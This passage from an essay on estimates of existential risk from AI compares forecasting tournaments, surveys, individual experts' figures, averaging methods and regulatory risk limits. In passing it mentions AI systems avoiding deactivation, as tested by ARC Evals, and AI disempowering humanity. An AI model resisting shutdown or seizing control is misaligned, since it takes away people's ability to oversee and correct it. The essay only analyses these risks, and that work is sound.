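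They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The contrast between short and long range is weak evidence of bias, though, because someone who believes that only systems far beyond today's are dangerous would honestly give the same pattern of answers.

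The discussion may also have been too limited to change minds. Some participants recalled losing motivation over the months, and posting on the forum was optional by the time experts and superforecasters exchanged views. One superforecaster thought the organisers had spread participants' efforts to persuade each other over too many questions, 59 in all, instead of focusing on a few central disputes.

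The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants a better chance to resolve their disagreement in April and May 2023, in the study that produced the 20% and 0.12% quoted earlier. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The concerned experts were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

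The two groups' estimates still hardly converged. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

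The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, an evaluation group that later became METR, would find that AI systems had a set of worrying abilities, such as avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

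Even a good crux may close little of a gap because a consistent forecaster expects new evidence to leave their probability unchanged on average. Their current figure already allows for each possible result. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance of a bad test result. The concerned forecaster would move to 40% after a bad result and 15% after a good one, while the sceptic would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap of 19 points would widen to 37 after a bad result and narrow to 14.5 after a good one. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average gap is still 19 points, so the forecasters would not expect the test to bring them closer even though they would learn a lot from it.

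A near-term question is likely to narrow this kind of gap only if the two sides disagree about its answer. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. In the adversarial collaboration, one crux was highly informative for both groups: whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants might be deferring to their peers, but the Institute thinks it more likely that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information.

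The two groups' medians were much closer when the Institute asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and human wellbeing below four out of ten. Because the question changed both the event and the period, and the medians don't show how much each change contributed, we can't conclude from them that the sceptics expect the same disaster at a later date.

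The original question was also narrower than the phrase "existential catastrophe" suggests. It covered only extinction and a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It would not count an outcome where AI systems held all the power but billions of people lived on. One commenter, whose views were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI.

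### Near-term accuracy

If debate can't settle the matter, we might trust whoever has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament forecasts with the known answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

The AI experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, although both groups underestimated it. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts were in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, for example,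 and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. That forecast did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of "no AI catastrophe" would likewise be correct every year until one occurred, so accuracy on questions like these is little help in estimating the risk by 2100.

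The Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of long-term risk. Within the expert group, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. More accurate people tended to give lower risks only in the comparison sample from the general public. So there is no group of proven forecasters whose long-run figures we can adopt, at least until many more questions resolve in 2030.

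The experts' better record on AI progress might favour their higher estimates of risk if the superforecasters gave low figures only because they expected powerful AI to arrive late. A survey after the tournament allows a rough test of this explanation, because it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

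When both groups make the same assumption about AGI, the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Measured in orders of magnitude, the shared assumption removes less than a fifth of the disagreement. The superforecasters may well have been wrong about the pace of AI, but correcting that mistake would have left most of the disagreement in place.

### Who answers

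People who already worry about AI are more likely to study the risk, and probably more likely to answer questions about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about existential risk. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject.

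Self-selection among survey respondents can badly distort both the average and the median. If 80% of researchers in a field would put the risk at 1% and 20% would put it at 30%, the true average is 6.8%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to reply to a survey, they make up 43% of the replies and the average rises to 13.4%. The median stays at 1%, but it jumps to 30% if they are more than four times as likely to reply. Self-selection can't create disagreement that isn't there, though, and it doesn't explain why superforecasters differ so much from one another.

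*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of a broad sample of researchers. The 1,321 who answered one version of its question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members who answered an adapted version before an event on the subject at Harvard. Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the higher mean, but the audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, saw slightly different wording, and answered more than two years later, after considerable AI progress.

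A selection effect also works in the other direction. Collections of published estimates will tend to leave out low ones, because people who consider the whole scenario far-fetched often refuse to give a probability, and nobody seems to have surveyed the sceptics as a group.

### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement comes from how fragile people thought the world was before they formed opinions about AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A disagreement purely about machine learning wouldn't produce this pattern.

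The adversarial collaboration found similar differences. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened when more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached new continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting.

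Both sides reason from past cases, and neither set fits very well. Mammoths didn't design humans or test them before release, as developers can with AI systems, and the long record of gradual change comes from a world in which people were always the most capable planners. The choice between the two analogies is largely a matter of judgement, but it can change an estimate by orders of magnitude before anyone has discussed the facts about AI systems.

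80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds two more differences, based on an interview with Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research. Sceptics generally think the world is more resilient to catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. Both groups put the chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 at around 90%. Soares and Thorstad disagreed along the same lines.

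### Newer surveys and forecasts

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are old for this field. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a new panel of experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% for the deaths of more than 10% of people by those years. The new panel has different members, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that anybody became less worried. The figures for 2030 are almost the same, but the new one covers about four years instead of eight, which implies a higher risk per year.

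People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine said 70% or more.

The highest answer at the summit is only 19 times the lowest, compared with 100 billion times among the superforecasters. Some of this agreement comes from who was invited, since someone who puts the risk at 0.01% is unlikely to lead an organisation devoted to it. The question also combined two outcomes that some respondents wanted to separate. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended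 to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers.

The 2023 survey is still the main source of probabilities from AI researchers in general. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no deadline, so some of them may have been thinking of the next few decades and others of the next thousand years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a researcher could want a slowdown at almost any probability in that range, so this result can't replace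 the median of 5%.

Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published estimates of this risk, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

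The same caution applies to the Institute's new dashboard, which publishes risk forecasts from a group of leading models. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that their forecasts of the chance of AI killing about a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures don't contradict the 10% in Kauk's study, because the event in that study included disempowerment and had no deadline.

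### Named people

Lists of famous people's p(doom) are popular, but they usually omit which event the probability refers to and over what period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a list that ranges from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that definitions of "doom" vary. The next table adds the event and period where each person has given them.

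| Person | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade, from September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade, from September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (in 2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
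| Paul Christiano | 46% | Not given in the list | Not given in the list |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" (in September 2026) | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Not given in the list | Not given in the list |

Amodei's and Bengio's wording comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Christiano's newer statement comes from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. We can't tell from Christiano's two entries whether he has become more worried, because one is a number with no stated event and the other doesn't include a number.

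LeCun's figure seems to be someone else's conversion of his words into a number. He has declined to give an exact probability and has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. That would put the risk this century below about one in a million, a hundred times lower than the limit in the list.

Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, was answering the same ten-year question as Hubinger. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says "nobody knows how to estimate it". His 10% is better read as a refusal to rule out Hubinger's figure than as an independent estimate.

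Hubinger's own statement is unusually clear about both the event and the period, but the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade" in its opening summary and "within the next decade" in the article itself. If "this decade" ends in 2030, the shorter period more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1% to 2.4%. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

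Hubinger gave a 10% chance that everyone dies by 2036, while the Institute's experts gave a 2% chance of a much less severe disaster by 2050. They disagree by more than the factor of five between these figures, because a less severe disaster with 14 more years to happen should be more likely.

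## How wording and averaging change a probability

Two people with the same view of AI can report probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. Few people have a definite number in mind for a very unlikely event, so the form of the question influences the number they give. The method used to combine several answers into a single figure can also change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### Percentages and odds

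Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The Institute then asked the same sample the question again, with two changes. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Some later accounts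 exaggerate the drop by comparing the original 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

With Russell's limit of one in 100 million, the risk gap is two million for the public's first answer about AI and about three for the second, even though both answers covered the same event and period.

Because the Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each change mattered. People usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where the answer tends to lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in settings such as lotteries. The examples may also have suggested where a sensible answer would fall. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that when the Institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest probability left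 on the list. Those people may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their answers depended on which examples the Institute included.

A percentage can also overstate how worried someone is. Karger describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Dividing that figure by any acceptable risk would produce an enormous gap, even though Khan meant to sound reassuring.

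Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then moved to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around one in 50,000. This is only one case, but it shows that an answer given with examples isn't necessarily less trustworthy.

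When Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its staff expects a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter, since a drop of two orders of magnitude would take the AI experts' median for 2100 from 3% to 0.03%. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored the experts, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

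### Round numbers and fixed totals

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it (the XPT is the 2022 tournament). Rounding adds to both errors. On a form that takes only whole percentages, someone who believes the risk is 0.3% has to enter either 0, which makes the risk gap vanish, or 1, which makes it more than three times too large.

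Suppose that 100 people all believe the risk is 0.01%, but ten of them round it up to 1%. The mean rises to 0.109%, about eleven times too high, while the median stays at 0.01%. If 60 of them round up, the median rises to 1% as well, so a median protects well against a few such answers but not against a habit that most people share. Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suspects that most errors of this kind are overestimates, because 0.001% already feels like the smallest chance worth writing down.

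Asking people to divide a fixed total creates a different problem, because they tend to start near equal shares and adjust too little. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Equal shares would be 20% each, so a respondent who believes the risk is 0.1% but moves only nine-tenths of the way there from 20% will write about 2%. If the survey split the worst outcome into two options, their combined equal share would be 33% instead of 20%, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

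It is safer to ask about the disaster by itself and use totals only as a check afterwards. Pinsent suggests showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics has attributed four-fifths of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to revise one of the numbers.

Even when a definition is precise, people may picture a different event. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which means a loss of 99.99994%. Vasco Grilo, another reader who replied to Morris, guesses that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. Those would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, and they are probably much more likely.

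### Checking forecasts of rare events

Karger told 80,000 Hours that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. We can therefore learn little from it about how well people forecast one-in-a-million events.

If a forecaster makes n independent forecasts of rare events and none happens, the record is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 forecasts of one in a million without a single event, we could say only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the forecaster's figure.

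Scoring rules don't help much either. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, the penalty is 0.000001 for a forecast of one in a thousand and 0.000000000001 for a forecast of one in a million. The forecasts differ a thousandfold, but the difference in penalties is too small for any realistic prize to reward. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to collect a prize. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* repeats a joke among users of the forecasting site Metaculus that they should bet low on existential questions, since they won't get a score if everyone is dead.

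The 2022 tournament avoided this problem with reciprocal scoring. Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, and not only for AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) reports their estimates of the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put it at 0.4%, and the fifth with the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

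Clancy thinks the people who best predicted others' views plausibly also understood the opposing arguments best. But they may have predicted well because their own views were close to the group's median, since people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. In a group with a low median, those people will mostly give low estimates of risk. The method can't detect an error that the whole group shares, because people who share it would still predict each other's answers correctly.

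Researchers can at least test people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger reported early signs, from a few hundred participants, that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Morris describes plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to score them in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. The results would matter for policy because some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger.

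Someone who did well on these tests might still estimate AI risk badly. People who guess the risk from lightning well draw on a lifetime of hearing how rarely it kills people, but nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an AI system.

### Averaging five experts

Suppose five experts put the probability of the same disaster at 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. There are at least three reasonable ways to summarise their answers.

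The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 5.2%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The geometric mean of odds requires converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.25, 0.0526, 0.0101, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The fifth root of their product is 0.00168, which converts back to a probability of 0.17%. With a limit of one in 100 million, the risk gap is 5.2 million, one million or about 167,000, depending only on which of these three summaries is used.

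The next table changes one expert's answer at a time.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1% | 0.17% |
| Highest answer is 60%, not 20% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.24% |
| Middle answer is 3%, not 1% | 5.6% | 3% | 0.21% |
| Lowest answer is one in a billion, not one in a million | 5.2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Lowest answer is zero | 5.2% | 1% | 0% |

If one of the experts has the correct probability, and each is equally likely to be that person, the rules of probability make the arithmetic mean the right summary. People who compare policies by expected deaths or expected losses favour it because a 20% chance of disaster adds far more expected deaths than the low answers can offset. However, one person can dominate the mean. The highest answer here supplies 77% of the total, and without that expert the mean would be 1.5%.

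The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. A median is the middle answer, so a careless 99% or a stray zero hardly affects it. For the same reason, it discards real information. A median of 1% would stay at 1% even if the two most worried experts were certain of disaster.

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, has defended the geometric mean of odds. It treats a tenfold difference in odds as equally important anywhere on the scale, so a well-informed expert who says "one in a million" counts for more than one who says "below 1%". It also handles new evidence consistently. If all five experts see a result that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean is influenced most by differences between tiny probabilities, where people's numbers depend heavily on the wording and nobody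 can check them. Analysts also have to alter or drop every answer of exactly zero, since a single zero makes the whole result zero.

Some forecasters also push the combined answer away from 50%, reasoning that each expert holds only part of the evidence. This often improves accuracy on ordinary questions but reduces it when the whole group leans the wrong way. For instance, raising the combined odds to the power of 1.5 would cut the 0.17% to 0.007%.

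The arithmetic mean seems the best starting point for deciding how much to spend on safety, because expected losses depend on it. An honest report would also give the other two summaries and show how much of the mean comes from the few highest estimates.

### Averages over a chain of steps

The choice of average becomes more confusing when every factor in a chain such as Carlsmith's is uncertain. *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, examines this uncertainty. It was written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if people build AGI. The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tried to explain why humanity sees no alien civilisations. They argued that the average number of civilisations may be high even when there is a large chance that ours is the only one.

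The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's chain that had no 2070 deadline and covered only disasters from out-of-control AI. The author treated the answers for each factor as a probability distribution. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each factor, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

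Before the simulation, the survey's estimate was 18.7%. The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 results was 1.6%. This is the essay's headline figure, but its author puts more weight on the spread. About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

A smaller example with three factors shows where the low-risk worlds come from. Each factor is independently either 10% or 90%, with equal probability.

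| Factors at 90% | Chance of this combination | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half of the possible worlds have a risk below 1%, because a single low factor makes the product small and high factors can't offset it. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, but the arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same result as setting every factor to its average of 50% and multiplying.

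This is the basis for the main criticism of the 1.6% figure. When factors are independent, replacing each single value with a range that has the same mean doesn't lower the average risk. Almost all of the drop from the essay's simple mean of about 15% to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean. Critics argue that someone who doesn't know which world they live in should act on the simple mean, because the rare dangerous worlds account for most of the expected harm. The essay's author partly agrees, and says that most measures worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding after it.

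Another criticism is that the simulation mixes different people's estimates at random, so it can pair one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will often also think that people will fail to contain a misaligned system. Treating these linked factors as independent makes the average risk too low, as it did with the four safeguards in the competent and incompetent worlds.

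Two of Carlsmith's reviewers show how large this effect can be. Kokotajlo's six factors multiply to 44% and Thorstad's to almost zero, so the average of the two products is 22%. Mixing their factors at random gives an average of only 4.4%. The essay's author acknowledges that the method fails when factors are correlated, and that the survey measures what a particular community believes. All 42 people could be too worried or not worried enough, so their disagreement isn't the same as a distribution of possible worlds.

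The advice to look at the spread still holds. A 15% risk might mean that nearly all possible worlds are moderately dangerous, or that most are fairly safe and a few are terrible. In the latter case, finding out which kind of world we live in could be very valuable before anyone commits trillions of dollars. In the survey, the factor that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether AI systems that seek power could go on to disempower nearly everyone. The result held up fairly well in versions that used only the self-described experts or that adjusted figures from Carlsmith and the reviewers, with 35–40% of worlds still below 3% risk.

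### When the calculation may be wrong

All these methods take the experts' reasoning at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. This possibility adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

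A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In one of their examples, physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create "strange matter" capable of consuming the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at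 less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

A flaw in the reasoning behind a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, however, almost any other answer is higher. A low estimate can still be useful, especially if a second, independent argument supports it, which reduces the chance that all the reasoning is wrong. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used three successive arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it were wrong.

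P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. Thorstad's probability of 0.00002% for an AI catastrophe by 2070 shows how much it matters. If there is a 10% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's original 5%, the total is 0.5%, or 25,000 times Thorstad's figure. If the chance of a flaw is instead 1%, and the risk given a flaw is 0.1%, the total is about 0.001%. Thorstad's 0.00002% contributes almost nothing to either total, so it is a poor figure to use when estimating a risk gap.

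Very high estimates have the same weakness, except that a possible flaw lowers them. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, Yampolskiy's 99.9% falls to about 90%, which makes survival nearly a hundred times more likely. An estimate of 10% would fall only to 9.5%.

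## Choosing an acceptable level of risk

Regulators have not set an acceptable probability of extinction by AI, so anyone calculating a risk gap has to choose one. They can use a limit from another dangerous industry, compare AI with natural disasters, or work out how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. The results range from about one in 100 million per year to a one-time risk of nearly 50%.

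### Limits from other industries

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed risk limits from several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. The next table gives some of the best-known limits. The American nuclear figures come from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the others come from Koessler and colleagues. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

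| Event | Limit or goal | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to the fuel, even if no radiation escapes |
| Large early release (US) | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | A large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can leave |
| Large release (US) | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year | A large escape at any time |
| Early death from a reactor accident (US) | 1 in 2 million per year | An average person within a mile of the plant |
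| Cancer death from a reactor (US) | 1 in 500,000 per year | An average person within ten miles of the plant |
| Death from a nuclear plant (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | A member of the public |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure (US) | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | One kind of failure that prevents safe flight and landing |

The NRC based its two goals for individual deaths on the risks people already face. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals are for judging regulations, and a plant doesn't have to prove it meets them to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners decided calculations of reactor risk were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The staff tried for years to define a "large release" and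 gave up in 1993.

The aviation limit, which looks like the strictest in the table, covers only one kind of failure for one hour of flight. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, asks designers to make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". The limit for this dates back to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flying hours and faults in aircraft systems caused perhaps a tenth of them, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. To improve on that, regulators aimed for less than one such accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 kinds of failure that could be fatal, each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year could meet the overall target and still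 have a one in 1,100 chance of a fatal system failure.

Anyone who borrows a risk limit from another field therefore also has to say what it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same in total. The reactor goals apply to each reactor separately, so a country with 100 reactors that only just met the core-damage goal would expect one case of core damage per century. A limit on extinction by AI has to cover every AI system in the world. If ten companies shared a limit of one in 100 million equally, each would get one in a billion.

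Regulators agree fairly well on the acceptable risk to an individual, and many use one in a million per year. They agree much less on accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The risk gap therefore differs by a factor of 100,000 depending on which figure an author uses.

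Many regulators, including the British nuclear regulator, also use two risk limits. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British limits are 100 times apart, so an author's "acceptable" level of risk depends heavily on which limit they choose.

### Is one in 100 million a reactor standard?

Russell has said that AI companies should prove they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" (full statement in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The NRC's figures don't support the comparison. Russell's limit is 50 times stricter than the goal for a neighbour's risk of early death, 100 times stricter than the guideline for a large release, 1,000 times stricter than the guideline for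 a large early release, and 10,000 times stricter than the goal for core damage. None of these NRC figures is a legal requirement.

The figure of one in 100 million appears once in the NRC's history. In 1981 Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, proposed it as a design target for one person's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant, but the NRC never adopted it. The figure itself is doubtful, because the same passage also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is one in ten million.

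Estimated risks for new reactor designs are at least ten times lower than for reactors now running, so some designs may come closer to Russell's figure. But those are estimates of what a design achieves, and in 1990 the commissioners refused to make the industry's own stricter target for core damage a rule. Russell could reasonably argue that AI deserves a far stricter limit than the reactor standard, because losing control of it would be far worse than a meltdown.

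### Natural disasters as a benchmark

In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, Russell gave another basis for the same number. He said the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk from "asteroids and so on", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This basis fits the number better, because the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. One such impact per 100 million years is therefore at least a plausible rate, although a single impact is weak evidence for any rate.

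Asteroids are only part of the background risk, though. Growiec and Prettner say that humanity could probably expect to survive at least a few hundred thousand years, and perhaps millions, if natural risks were the only danger. They think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. If we assume a million years without the weapons, the background risk is one in a million per year from nature alone, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 with the weapons included. Used as limits, these figures are 100 to 10,000 times looser than Russell's.

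The case for a natural benchmark is that an added risk well below the background would barely change humanity's prospects. However, an added risk equal to the background would double the total. The NRC allowed an extra 0.1% of the background risk, which for an asteroid risk of one in 100 million per year would mean one in 100 billion per year. Living with a natural risk also does not show that people find it acceptable. People did not choose the risk from asteroids, and astronomers search for dangerous ones so that someone can try to deflect them.

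### Weighing benefits against risk

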